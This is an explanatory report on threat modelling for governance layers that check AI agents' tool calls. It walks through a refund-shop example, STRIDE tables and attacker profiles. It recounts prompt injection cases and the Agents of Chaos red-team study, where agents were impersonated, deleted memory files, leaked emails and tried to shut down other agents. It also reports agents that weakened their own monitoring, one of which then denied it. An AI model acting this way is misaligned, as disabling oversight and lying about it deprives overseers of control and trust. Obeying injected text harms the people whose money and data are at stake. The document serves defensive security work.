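# Threat modelling for runtime governance layers between AI agents and their tools

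## What does a runtime governance layer do, and what is a threat model of one?

A runtime governance layer is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes before a tool carries it out, then passes the action on, blocks it, or holds it until a person approves. Companies put these layers in front of agents that can spend money or change records, because a language model sometimes picks the wrong action and outsiders can trick it into doing so. The layer often holds passwords and keys that the agent never sees. It is worth attacking because whoever controls it can do everything its agents can, and usually more.

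A threat model is a structured account of what a system protects, who might attack it, where and with what effect, and what its owners do about it. A threat model of a governance layer treats the layer itself as the target, although much of the writing about these products describes it only as a defence.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is software that lets a large language model choose each next step. It acts through tools, such as a web search, a file reader or a payment service. In a tool call, the agent names a tool and supplies its arguments, and other software runs the tool. Shaw (2026) argues in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* that the call should be checked before the tool runs, because text the agent reads can steer the model's choice of tool and arguments.

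Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The agent's software connects to a tool server and receives a list of tools with their names, descriptions and expected arguments. The model picks a tool based on the descriptions and fills in the arguments, and the server executes the call. Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that this sequence has no built-in step that checks whether the agent may call that tool with those arguments. A large revision of the protocol followed in July. According to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), a gateway can now route calls by a header instead of inspecting each message's contents, which reduces the work an intermediary on that path has to do.

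Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A customer might write to a shop about a broken lamp and add a hidden line telling the assistant to refund five other orders. Telling the model to ignore such lines helps only partly. Microsoft tried 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate prompts on a setup whose only protection was safety rules in the prompt, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The exact figure deserves little weight, because Microsoft ran the test internally and has a remedy to offer, and the rate surely varies with the model. But even a 1% success rate is too high for most shops if each successful attack pays out money.

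### A refund, step by step

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent with three tools. `read_order` looks up an order, `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer, and `send_email` writes to them. Refunds up to $100 go through automatically, but larger ones need a person's approval.

The rule depends on an argument, the amount, so a list of permitted tools can't express it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) makes the same point about a command that sets how many copies of a service run. The command is routine unless it sets the number to zero, which stops the service. The layer therefore has to inspect the arguments of a call.

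Now a customer asks for $60 back, and the agent proposes `issue_refund` with an order number and that amount.

1. The proposal arrives at the *request ingress*, the interface through which agents submit actions to the layer. The ingress rejects anything malformed.
2. The layer checks the agent's credential. It ties the proposal to the identity that the credential proves, whatever name the request itself contains.
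3. The layer looks in the *capability registry*, the record of which tools exist, how their makers describe them and which agents may use them. The support agent has an entry for `issue_refund`.
4. The *policy engine* compares 60 with 100 and returns "allow". Its other possible answers are "deny" and "hold for approval".
5. The layer writes the request and the decision to the *audit store*, which keeps them for later investigation.
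6. The *tool proxy* calls the payment provider with the shop's key. It passes the result back to the agent and adds it to the audit store.

This sequence follows AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0001* (2026), the design document for the AEGIS governance architecture of AEGIS Operations LLC. (Three unrelated projects share the name: the acacian/aegis software, a research firewall, and a framework from the analyst firm Forrester.) The last two steps record the refund and then issue it, in that order, because a crash between them then leaves the shop with a record of a refund that never happened, which is much easier to sort out than a refund with no record.

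Real engines may weigh more than one number. *AEGIS End-to-End Request Flow* (Tannenbaum, 2026) traces an agent's query to a customer database at 2:15 in the morning. The engine adds points for the agent (10), the type of action (15), the sensitivity of the data (18) and the setting, a production system outside office hours (15), then subtracts 5 for a good history. The total is 53. Scores from 31 to 60 mean "allow with restrictions", in this case at most 10,000 rows, while a score of 61 would send the query to a person and 81 would block it. The example's timeline gives about 12 milliseconds for the whole decision, but this figure is illustrative. Shaw measured a working system on a laptop and got medians between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds, depending on where the check was placed.

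For a $240 refund, the engine instead returns "hold" at step 4, and the proposal waits for a supervisor. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed around this case. Any action that changes data becomes a draft for human review unless a policy explicitly permits direct execution. While the proposal waits for approval, a colleague may refund the same order by hand. To catch such changes, an optional stronger version of the protocol has the gateway store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the order's state when it creates the draft. The gateway computes the hash again just before execution and refuses to pay if the two differ.

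The layer can also be changed through two other routes, neither of which carries refund requests. The *policy management plane* consists of the interfaces and storage through which people write, approve and deploy policies. The $100 limit is stored there. If someone changes it to $10,000, the engine will still work as designed and approve a $9,000 refund. The *CI/CD pipeline* automatically builds, tests and releases the layer's code and policies, and a change inserted there could stop the engine from comparing refunds with the limit at all.

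### When a check cannot finish

If the registry is down or the policy engine crashes during a check, a layer that *fails closed* refuses the action, while one that *fails open* allows it. The AEGIS design fails closed throughout. If the registry is unavailable, the layer denies the request or passes it to a higher authority, and if the audit store can't save a record, the layer blocks high-risk actions. AEGIS's separate engine specification extends this to any internal failure.

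Not every product makes that choice. When no usable decision is available, Shaw's own system, Oathpost, by default lets the call proceed and raises an alert, even for agents for which the operator has switched enforcement on. Shaw found that one of Oathpost's four front ends never consulted the decision service when an argument was an integer of 2<sup>53</sup> or more. That front end refused the call without leaving a decision record if the fail mode was set to closed, but if it was set to open, nothing stopped the call and only a counter went up.

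Failing open can be reasonable, though, because if the layer fails closed, an attacker who crashes it can stop every refund in the shop. Operators have to choose for each tool whether the layer should fail open or closed. For `issue_refund`, a delay is almost certainly better than an unchecked payment, but the choice is less obvious for `read_order`.

It also helps to ask which failures a vendor's "fail closed" covers. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the company's governance software denies access when an error occurs during policy evaluation, but warns that it allows everything by default if no policies are loaded. Having no policies doesn't trigger a denial because there is no check to fail.

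### Kinds of product in 2026

Products differ mainly in where they intercept the action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such systems, compares the main options. An in-process library runs inside the agent's own program and wraps each tool. It has access to the customer's original message as well as the proposed refund, but a compromised agent process may be able to bypass it. A gateway is a separate service between the agent and its tools. It receives the full tool name and arguments, but not the customer's message unless someone passes that along, and it misses any call that takes another route. Enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system, is the hardest to bypass, but it detects only that a network connection is opening, not that the connection carries a $60 refund.

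Gateways are the most active part of the market. Agent Security Index's *The best open-source MCP gateways in 2026* (2026) compares eight, including ones from IBM, Docker, Microsoft and Red Hat. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI Agent Gateway*, reports on another, from Tuskira, which keeps credentials out of the agents' configuration and checks every MCP call against a profile. Kernel-level systems are more experimental. A kernel usually can't easily read MCP calls, so Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, writes a new operating system, Anima OS, whose kernel handles the calls and can therefore read them. Few organisations will want to change operating systems for this. Many will combine products instead, and Shaw notes that a single deployment often has several interception points.

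Microsoft documents the limitations of its Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), governance software it released as open source in April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists seven packages, including a policy engine, an identity system for agents and a runtime with an emergency stop. Developers attach AGT to existing extension points in agent frameworks, or put it between an MCP client and its tool servers. AGT works at the application level and does not isolate the agent from the operating system.

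### Anderson's reference monitor

The basic design is much older than AI agents. In 1972 the US Air Force had a security problem because people with different clearances were running programs on the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that defences against outsiders were largely adequate, but that the machines had no defence against a user with legitimate access who tried to "subvert through programming the mechanism upon which security depends". An agent influenced by a malicious email is in much the same position, because it is already inside the system with a valid credential.

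Anderson proposed the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation.

The layer must always be invoked, a requirement Anderson applied even to the operating system itself. In the shop, the layer can enforce the $100 rule only if nothing reaches the payment provider by another path, such as through a forgotten copy of the payment key in the agent's configuration. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent decides whether to consult the policy engine, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through the engine. Only enforced compliance supports verifiable guarantees. It depends on the whole deployment, so no vendor can supply it as part of a product.

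The mechanism must be tamper-proof. Anderson thought this needed little argument, since nobody can vouch for the integrity of a mechanism that someone can alter. In a governance layer, the requirement covers the refund limit and the registry entries as well as the program code. These settings affect what happens as much as the engine does and, unlike the engine, they are meant to be edited.

The last requirement is that the mechanism be small enough for analysis and tests to establish that it is correct. Operating systems of 1972 ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate one. Governance layers are also hard to validate. Shaw made 350 small, deliberate changes to Oathpost's two policy engines and their shared helper code, then ran the test cases on each altered version. Of the versions that would load, 25% passed every test. Some of those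 changes probably made no difference to behaviour, so the true share of missed faults is lower, but these tests came from someone who was looking hard for faults.

The first and last requirements also conflict, since every extra path the monitor covers adds code to verify. Son counted 59 paths from agents to the rest of Anima OS and disclosed that six, all leading to real resources, did not yet pass through the check, even though the system was built from scratch for that purpose.

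### Threats to the layer itself

A runtime governance layer exists to stop threats such as a hidden line in a customer's email that causes the agent to propose a $5,000 refund. In that case, the policy engine holds the refund and a supervisor rejects it. The layer itself is under threat if someone logs in to the policy management plane and raises the refund limit to $10,000. The next fraudulent claim for $5,000 then goes through with a clean audit record, even if the agent is behaving correctly.

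Four terms help to describe such threats. An *asset* is something worth protecting, which here means the payment key, the refund rule and the audit records. An *attack surface* is a place where an attacker can send input to a system, change its data or read from it, such as the login page of the policy management plane. An *attack vector* is a way of exploiting a surface, such as guessing an administrator's password on that page. A *trust boundary* is a line that data or requests cross between parties that trust each other to different degrees. One runs between the agent and the request ingress, because the agent reads customers' emails and the layer can't assume that the agent's proposals are trustworthy.

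Several published designs exclude threats to the governance layer itself. Errico treats the policy engine and policy store as trusted, says that a compromise of the system "undermines all guarantees", and puts denial-of-service attacks on it out of scope. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists seven threats and excludes compromise of the decision-making component from all of them. Zhu and colleagues offer no guarantee against a malicious administrator. These exclusions are reasonable in a paper about what a mechanism achieves, because it has to assume that the mechanism works, but an organization that deploys the mechanism can't make that assumption.

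The two kinds of threat are not always easy to tell apart. Shaw's oversized integer reaches the layer as an argument in an ordinary tool call, as an injected refund would, but it defeats the check itself. Conversely, an attacker who obtains three $90 refunds gets past the layer without attacking it, because the policy is too weak. Each refund satisfies the rule, and AGT would allow all three because, by Microsoft's account, it does not connect sequences of individually permitted actions.

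### The six STRIDE categories

STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types, named for their initials. Analysts use it to avoid stopping at the first few threats that come to mind. Each example below is an attack on the shop's governance layer.

| Category | Meaning | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief with the support agent's credential submits refunds in its name. |
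| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder edits the stored limit from $100 to $10,000. |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | A supervisor approves a $900 refund for a friend and later denies it, and the audit store shows only "approved". |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to people who should not have it | An outsider reads the audit store and collects customers' names and purchases. |
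| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | An attacker floods the request ingress until genuine refunds get no answer. |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A clerk who may only view held refunds finds a way to approve them. |

One incident often fits several rows. An intruder who uses an administrator's stolen password to change the refund limit has committed spoofing and then tampering, so arguing over which label is correct wastes time.

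A bigger risk is filling in the table and forgetting which system it is about. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* and ATM-1, the threat model that AEGIS (2026) published for its own architecture, both contain a STRIDE table that mixes attacks on the layer with attacks the layer ought to prevent. Under tampering, both list altered policies, which is an attack on the layer. Under information disclosure, Microsoft's example is an agent that leaks secrets through its tools, and ATM-1's is unauthorized reading of data, both of which a working layer ought to prevent. Neither row mentions the data that the layer collects, although its audit store may well hold a record of every customer who asked for a refund.

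STRIDE also categorizes kinds of harm but not where they occur, so an analyst has to ask the six questions about each component. For spoofing, the analyst asks who really sent the proposal at the request ingress, and who really wrote the release in the CI/CD pipeline.

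## How are the attackers and the attack surfaces listed?

An analyst who asks the six STRIDE questions about every component needs a full list of the components and of everyone who can reach them. Building that list in a fixed order helps, because people who start by imagining attacks tend to stop at the ones they have read about.

1. Name the assets.
2. Draw the data flows, meaning every path on which data or a request enters, leaves or moves through the layer.
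3. Mark the trust boundaries that the flows cross.
4. For each component, ask who can write to it, who can read it and who can stop it.
5. Apply STRIDE at each crossing.

Published procedures differ mainly in how finely they divide the work of listing attackers and attack surfaces. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* spreads it over five of ten phases. The other five cover business context, countermeasures, code checks, residual risk and documentation. Cullis' *Threat model* (2026) covers a gateway that a company runs between its agents and their tools. For each component, it describes the data flow, lists the STRIDE threats, points to the countermeasure in the code and states what that countermeasure leaves uncovered.

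### The procedure on the refund agent

The shop's assets include the payment key, the refund rule, the audit records, the ability to pay refunds and supervisor approvals. A supervisor's approval counts because anyone who can fake one can pay out any sum. Agentic Threat Modeling follows each asset from its creation to its deletion. The payment provider issues the key, a secrets store keeps it, and the tool proxy loads it and sends it with every call. A copy may also end up in an error log, and the old key may still work after the shop has replaced it. Both are easy to miss because nobody intended them.

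The path of a $60 refund is only one of the data flows. The payment provider's replies go back to the agent. Policy edits, new releases and tool descriptions enter the layer, and investigators query the audit store. A held refund goes to a supervisor with the agent's explanation. Because the agent wrote that explanation after reading the customer's email, the customer's words can reach the supervisor by a path that looks entirely internal.

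Step 4 gives this table for the shop:

| Component | Who can write to it | Who can read it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request ingress | The support agent, anyone with its credential, and customers indirectly through their emails | Whoever runs the network between agent and layer | Anyone who can flood it |
| Policy engine | Developers who release its code | Developers, and partly the agent, from the answers it gets | Anyone whose request can crash it |
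| Policy management plane | Policy authors, administrators | The same people, and whoever handles backups | Administrators |
| Capability registry | Its administrators, and tool makers through their descriptions | Every agent | Database administrators |
| Approval queue | Supervisors, and the agent through its explanations | Supervisors | Anyone who can trigger hundreds of held refunds |
| Tool proxy | Developers, and the payment provider through its replies | Administrators of its machine | The payment provider, by not answering |
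| Audit store | Every component that logs, database administrators | Investigators, database administrators | Anyone who can fill its disk |
| CI/CD pipeline | Developers, maintainers of outside packages | Developers | The company that hosts it |

"Can" refers to what someone is able to do, whatever their job description says. A database administrator should not edit audit records, but an administrator whose account permits it belongs in the table.

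A full analysis then takes all six STRIDE categories to every crossing. Two threats from each are enough to show the kind of result:

| Crossing | Threats |
|---|---|
| Agent to request ingress | Repudiation: two agents share a credential, so nobody can tell which one asked. Information disclosure: a refusal message reveals the exact limit. |
| Policy author to management plane | Spoofing: someone takes over an author's open session. Elevation of privilege: an author approves their own edit. |
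| Tool maker to registry | Tampering: a description changes after its review. Spoofing: a stranger registers a tool under a familiar name. |
| Held refund to supervisor | Tampering: the explanation mentions $24 while the call asks for $240. Denial of service: a flood of held refunds buries the genuine ones. |
| Tool proxy to payment provider | Spoofing: a fake provider receives the key. Denial of service: the provider stalls, and calls pile up. |
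| Components to audit store | Tampering: an intruder inserts false records. Information disclosure: a log entry contains the payment key. |
| Outside package to CI/CD pipeline | Tampering: a new version contains hostile code. Elevation of privilege: that code runs with the engine's rights. |

### ATM-1's five attackers

The tables name people by role, most of whom are honest. An attacker profile describes which of these positions a hostile party starts from. For ATM-1, AEGIS (2026) defined five:

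- An outside opportunist knows little about the system, scans the internet for exposed interfaces and tries leaked passwords. At the shop, this person finds a request ingress that someone left open to the internet.
- A compromised internal agent or service has valid credentials and sends well-formed requests for bad purposes.
- A privileged insider, such as an administrator or policy author, can edit policy files, grant tools without the usual approval and suppress audit entries.
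- A supply-chain attacker alters a library or build system on which the layer depends, and may leave the hostile code dormant for months or years.
- A malicious AI agent uses its own valid credential and looks for ways around the policy. At the shop it might propose refunds of $90, $100 and $110, find that only the last is held, and stay at $100 from then on.

AEGIS sets out what each can reach in a matrix:

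| Attacker | Network | Credentials | Signing keys | Configuration | Audit records | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside opportunist | Internet only | None | None | No | No | Low |
| Compromised internal agent | Internal and internet | Valid | No | Limited | No | Moderate |
| Privileged insider | Internal and management | Valid | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Supply-chain attacker | Upstream build | Not applicable | Not applicable | Through altered software | No | Very high |
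| Malicious AI agent | Internal, authorized | Its own | No | No | Limited | Moderate |

The matrix is best read as showing the access each attacker starts with. An opportunist who guesses an administrator's password quickly gains most of the insider's access. The matrix gives the supply-chain attacker no access to audit records, yet AEGIS's description of that attacker includes tampering with the audit logging. Both statements can be true if "access" means a login, since hostile code inside the engine can alter records without one. But a reader who uses only the matrix to plan how to protect the audit store will overlook this attacker.

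ATM-1's table omits some likely attackers. Its opportunist uses scanners, malformed requests and leaked passwords, but never writes to the agent, so the table has no row for the person who emails the shop a hidden instruction. That person appears only through the agent that the email compromises. The table also has no row for a tool server that returns false results. Tallam treats both as separate adversaries. Agent Assembly's *Threat model*, written for a system that checks agents' calls at a central gateway, adds a careless integrator, who means no harm but puts secrets into tool arguments or gives an agent too many tools. I expect most companies have someone like this.

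Insiders are the hardest group to classify, because the layer can't run without them. Cullis calls the operator of its gateway "semi-trusted". The operator can read the gateway's database file, but certain changes, such as saving a policy, can require a second administrator's approval. Cullis acknowledges that two administrators working together can defeat this safeguard, and that one administrator who holds every role has full control by design.

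### Why treat the agent itself as hostile?

The shop's own support agent belongs on the list of attackers alongside thieves, even though it usually does its job, partly because a compromised agent may bypass any check inside its own process. Agent Assembly's library scans for secrets inside that process, but the system scans every event again outside the agent and ignores any claim that the data is already clean.

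Another reason is that a layer can't detect why an agent proposed an action. A proposed $5,000 refund looks the same whether a customer injected the instruction or the model misread an order. Apache Magpie (2026) is the threat model of a framework that open-source maintainers use to run agents on their own computers. It therefore concludes that the framework's command checker should treat an injected instruction and an honest mistake identically. It defines a "steered agent" only by what it can do. This attacker can produce any command text and write any file inside its sandbox, an area isolated from the rest of the machine. Outside the sandbox, it can act only through the enforcement layer or with the operator's approval. The definition is easy to test because it doesn't depend on motive.

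Unlike ATM-1, which includes a malicious agent, *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for software that runs agents under a host application's control, treats the language model as unreliable rather than malicious. The model may misunderstand a policy, or outsiders may manipulate it, but it has no hostile aims of its own. Both views put the check outside the model, so the difference hardly matters for most design decisions, but it does matter for testing. If only one odd argument in a million gets past the refund rule, a model that errs at random will seldom find it, while a model that searches for gaps may find it in an afternoon and then use it every time. A shop that tests only with typical customer emails has therefore tested for an unreliable model but not for a malicious one.

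### What happened in *Agents of Chaos*

AEGIS supports its compromised-agent profile with an experiment from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Six agents, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Each had its own virtual machine and could use email, the chat service Discord and a command line. The agents could also edit their own instruction files, and nothing restricted which tools they called. Twenty researchers tried to break them over two weeks.

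A researcher who did not own the agent Ash changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the permanent user ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of the earlier suspicion and accepted the claim. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and accepted new instructions that reassigned administrative access.

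Requests that looked harmless also worked. After a researcher claimed to be short of time, Ash handed over a list of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine emails. Another agent refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email. A shop that relies on its agent to withhold card numbers faces the same risk, because the agent may refuse to state a number and then forward the order record that contains it.

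The most elaborate attack went through Ash's memory. A researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the Discord server on a web page that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. Ash kept returning to the page, so the researcher could influence it through edits without having to deceive it again. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, and when reminded to check the day, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server based on a list of banned members that the researcher had planted, and it shared the link with another agent unprompted.

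Stopping a component took less skill. One researcher stopped the email server by sending just over ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each.

Several attacks failed. An agent decoded an obfuscated message meant to spread to other agents, recognized its purpose and refused to post it. It also rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags. Another agent shared storage with the email server and could have edited stored emails directly, but it kept to the proper interface despite repeated attempts to persuade it otherwise. A table of who can write to what should still list this agent beside the email store, because only its own refusal prevented the edits. In another test, two agents rejected a stranger who claimed that their owner's account had been hijacked. They checked the claim by asking the account in question, but a hijacker would have given an equally reassuring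 answer.

The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Shapira and colleagues warn that a failed attempt proves little, since several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Newer models may well resist more of these tricks, but Shapira and colleagues think the underlying cause is harder to remove, because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and can't reliably separate them.

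The evidence is indirect for a governance layer, because the agents didn't have one. It supports ATM-1's compromised-agent profile well, since the agents did real damage with their own legitimate access. AEGIS also cites the impersonation of Ash's owner as a precedent for identity spoofing, but the fit is loose, because AEGIS's example is a forged certificate and nobody forged a credential here. The missing check was on the person giving Ash orders. Stronger authentication of agents would not have helped, because a layer that checked Ash's credential would have found it genuine and passed the request on to the policy engine.

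Similar behaviour has since been reported outside experiments. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

### Four lists of surfaces

ATM-1's table of attack surfaces, from AEGIS (2026), has nine entries: the request ingress, the policy management plane, the capability registry, the tool proxy, the audit store, the engine's own logic, the store of identities and credentials, communication with other organisations' layers, and the CI/CD pipeline. ATM-1's overview page has only six, so a team that copies the overview will leave out three.

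Microsoft lists six attack surfaces for AGT: prompts, retrieved context and memory; agent identity and delegation; tool calls and plugins; policies and configuration files; audit and observability; and CI/CD with package publishing. This list starts with what the agent reads, whereas ATM-1's list starts where the agent's request arrives.

Cullis analyses nine components of one product, including a licence verifier, the backend that stores signing keys, and a "policy bridge" through which other gateways can request decisions and add audit records. If the operator never sets the bridge's shared secret, any machine on the gateway's network can read policy decisions and write audit records. A generic list would be unlikely to include the bridge, and the main advantage of a per-component list is that it can cover such product-specific weaknesses. However, the list is useless for other products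 and covers only what the vendor ships.

MAESTRO takes the widest view. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists 50 threats across them:

1. Foundation models, such as a model with a hidden trigger.
2. Data operations, such as poisoned documents.
3. Agent frameworks, the software from which developers build agents.
4. Deployment and infrastructure.
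5. Evaluation and observability, which includes monitoring and logs.
6. Security and compliance.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, other agents and outside services.

This scheme splits a runtime governance layer across several of its layers. Agentic Threat Modeling's version places policy engines in layer 6, tool definitions in layer 3, and the screens where people review an agent's actions in layer 5. Huang's original is a poor guide to layer 6 because all seven threats listed there concern AI agents that work as security tools. Poisoned training data, for example, doesn't threaten a policy engine that only compares two numbers.

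The lists differ most on these parts of a deployment:

| Part | ATM-1 | AGT | Cullis | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine's code | Listed | Only its policies and settings | Listed | Layer 6 |
| Tool registry | Listed | Only as a way to evade rules | Listed | Layer 3 |
| Human approvers | Only as a trust boundary | Trust boundary and leftover risk | Only for administrators' changes | Layer 5 |
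| Agent memory | Absent | Listed | Absent | Layer 2 |
| Connection to the model provider | Absent | Absent | Listed | Layer 1 |
| Links between organisations | Listed | Absent | Excluded | Partly, in layer 7 |

Most of the lists omit human approvers, which is a serious gap for the shop. A supervisor must approve every refund above $100, and an attacker can target that person through the agent's explanation or through a high volume of requests. Microsoft names "unsafe decisions under time pressure" as a risk that remains after AGT's controls, but its list of surfaces has no entry for the approval step. Agentic Threat Modeling comes closest, with a combined pattern in which an attacker overwhelms the reviewers and exploits their trust in the agent.

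Memory is a more debatable entry because it belongs to the agent, and a layer receives only the proposals that result from it. AGT lists memory as a surface, but Microsoft acknowledges among the remaining risks that AGT controls tool calls, not the documents and context that agents absorb. Still, the constitution that Ash stored shows how one planted link can affect many later requests. For the shop, memory fits best beside customer emails, as a source of untrusted text behind the request ingress. It becomes a surface of the layer itself if the engine reads it when deciding, or if a supervisor reads text drawn from it.

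### Links between organisations

Some layers exchange information with layers elsewhere, which is called federation. In the AEGIS design, organisations publish signed reports about attempts to get around their controls, and others use these reports to score risk. Suppose the shop and a dozen other retailers warn each other about suspicious refund patterns. Without breaking into the shop's systems, a hostile participant could falsely report that ordinary $60 refunds are part of a fraud wave. The shop's engine would then raise its risk scores and start refusing honest customers.

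AEGIS calls this *federation signal poisoning*. Besides forging reports, an attacker can resend old ones that carry valid signatures, or enrol enough fake participants to outvote the real ones. Weak authentication of participants and gaps in how the system scores their trustworthiness make this easier. Signatures help against forgery, but they prove only who sent a report, so a genuine member can still send false ones.

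Of the four lists, only ATM-1's has a separate entry for links between organisations. Cullis's scope excludes services that connect several organisations because its repository does not contain them. But its gateway has code that decides whether another organisation's agents can be reached, so a customer who turns on such connections needs to analyse them separately. All the outside gateways that use the policy bridge sign with one shared secret, so if one partner sends false records, the signature can't show which partner sent them. Cullis acknowledges that a compromised but trusted gateway can write believable false records.

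### Is STRIDE too narrow for agents?

Huang argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to fool a model. On this view, it also handles autonomous systems poorly and does not explicitly cover how several agents affect each other. MAESTRO is meant to fill these gaps.

The criticism is fair if the thing under analysis is the agent. But most of a governance layer is conventional software with logins, databases and network connections, which is what STRIDE was made for. Tallam usefully limits the threat model to what an agent does with its authority, leaving aside whether the model is aligned or can be tricked into producing bad text. Poisoned training data then needs no category of its own, because if it leads the support agent to propose a bad refund, the proposal still arrives at the request ingress and is checked against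 the same rule as any other. The same reasoning applies in Cullis, whose gateway picks the model provider from its own records and ignores the content of the request, so a prompt injection can't redirect the traffic.

This defence of STRIDE has two weak spots. One is that the method examines one crossing at a time, so it can miss attacks in which no single crossing is faulty. ATM-1 describes 100 agents that each make one permitted query and together extract 100 gigabytes. The harm is information disclosure, but every request is authentic, unaltered, logged and authorized, so an analyst who checks the requests one by one finds nothing wrong. An analyst who also asked about sequences and totals would catch this attack, along with the shop's three $90 refunds.

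The other weak spot appears when the layer contains a model. Suppose the shop replaces the supervisor with a second language model that reads each held refund and decides whether to approve it. Text in a customer's email can now manipulate the check as well as the agent, so the threats to AI security tools that Huang describes, which seemed irrelevant to a fixed rule, apply fairly well to the shop. The choice of method therefore depends less on whether the deployment involves AI than on whether any decision-making component uses it.

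### Trust assumptions

Every threat model assumes that some things are safe, since otherwise the analysis would never end. The list of attack surfaces then tends to omit them, even though an attacker can start with them.

| Threat model | What it takes as safe |
|---|---|
| ATM-1 | Cryptography, the engine's handling of the policy language, an encrypted and isolated network, the host, the identity provider, append-only audit storage |
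| Cullis | The host, the certificate authorities behind encrypted connections, the check of software signatures, the model providers, the vault for keys, the clock |
| Tallam | The decision-making component, digital signatures, sealed audit records |
| Jin and colleagues | The host application, the enforcement code, the operating system |
| Apache Magpie | The operator, the software that runs the agent, the model providers |
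| Agent Assembly | The gateway, by implication |

The last row shows how easily this can go unnoticed. Agent Assembly sensibly keeps its policies in the gateway so that agents can't change them. But the adversaries it lists are three kinds of agent and a careless integrator. It doesn't include an attacker who logs in to the gateway and edits a policy, which is the threat that would hurt the refund shop most.

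AEGIS (2026) is more open about its assumptions and states which attacks become possible if each one fails. But three of these assumptions overlap with ATM-1's own attack surfaces. For example, ATM-1 lists the audit store as an attack surface, but AEGIS also assumes that nobody can delete or modify the store's records. A reader who sees only the list of surfaces will think AEGIS has analysed tampering with the store, when it has partly just assumed that the store prevents it.

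Microsoft's threat model for AGT does not list its assumptions, but it warns that enforcement depends on correct initialization and names settings that undo enforcement, such as a permissive mode left on in production. In effect, the threat model assumes that whoever installs AGT is competent. MAESTRO is a method rather than a model of one system, so it leaves the assumptions to its users. Agentic Threat Modeling has them record every place where a system accepts data or commands without verification.

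Apache Magpie keeps the assumptions in its threat model visible by labelling each claim as stated in project documentation, confirmed by a maintainer, or only assumed or inferred. Only documented or confirmed claims can justify closing a security report. The project also lists unreviewed changes to its main code branch as a threat, because it has temporarily stopped requiring a second person's approval there.

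The shop can add each vendor's assumptions as rows to its own table, with the same three questions and a named owner. For example, Cullis assumes an accurate clock because its access tokens are valid only between certain times. The shop then has to find out who can change the clock on the gateway's machine. Anyone who can set it a day forward can make every token look expired, and refunds will stop until someone notices that the clock is wrong.

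## What can go wrong where requests enter and identities are checked?

In the first two steps of the $60 refund, the request ingress accepts the proposal and the layer ties it to an identity. That identity determines whose permissions every later step applies. If a thief passes for the support agent at this point, the refund can go to the thief even if the registry and the policy engine both work correctly. The ingress also has to check the store of identities and credentials to identify the caller, so a flaw in one often exposes the other.

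The best evidence comes from LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies put between their software and language model providers. It also relays MCP tool calls, holds keys for the services behind it and issues its own keys to callers, so its entrance does much the same job as the shop's. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that roughly a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM.

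### Stolen and forged tokens

An agent usually proves its identity with a token, a string that it sends with each request. The simplest kind is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has it. Tokens often leak in ordinary ways, such as through logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its logs could contain callers' Authorization headers, which carry the tokens, in plain text. This happened when an operator's custom check returned the whole request as its result. Administrators could read the tokens in the spending logs, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system.

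Attackers steal other tokens after breaking in. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on honeypots, decoy servers that record what intruders do. Some intruders read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because no file on the disk contained it.

An attacker may also forge a token. Many systems use JWTs, which are signed tokens that name the caller. If the server checks the signature with whatever method the token specifies, a forger can specify a weak one. AEGIS's *ATM-1 Attack Vectors & Exploitation Techniques* (2026) gives the example of a forged token with administrator rights that stays valid for 30 days. LiteLLM fixed a critical bypass in its JWT authentication in version 1.83.0 (CVE-2026-35030 in the public list of known flaws). The bypass affected only deployments that had turned on JWT authentication, which is off by default.

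AEGIS's *ATM-1 Mitigations & Defense Strategies* (2026) requires encrypted connections and has callers accept only particular certificates from the layer. These measures stop someone on the network from reading a token or changing an amount from $60 to $600. They don't protect tokens in logs or memory. Short lifetimes help more with those, because a token that expires after five minutes is useless to someone who finds it in yesterday's log.

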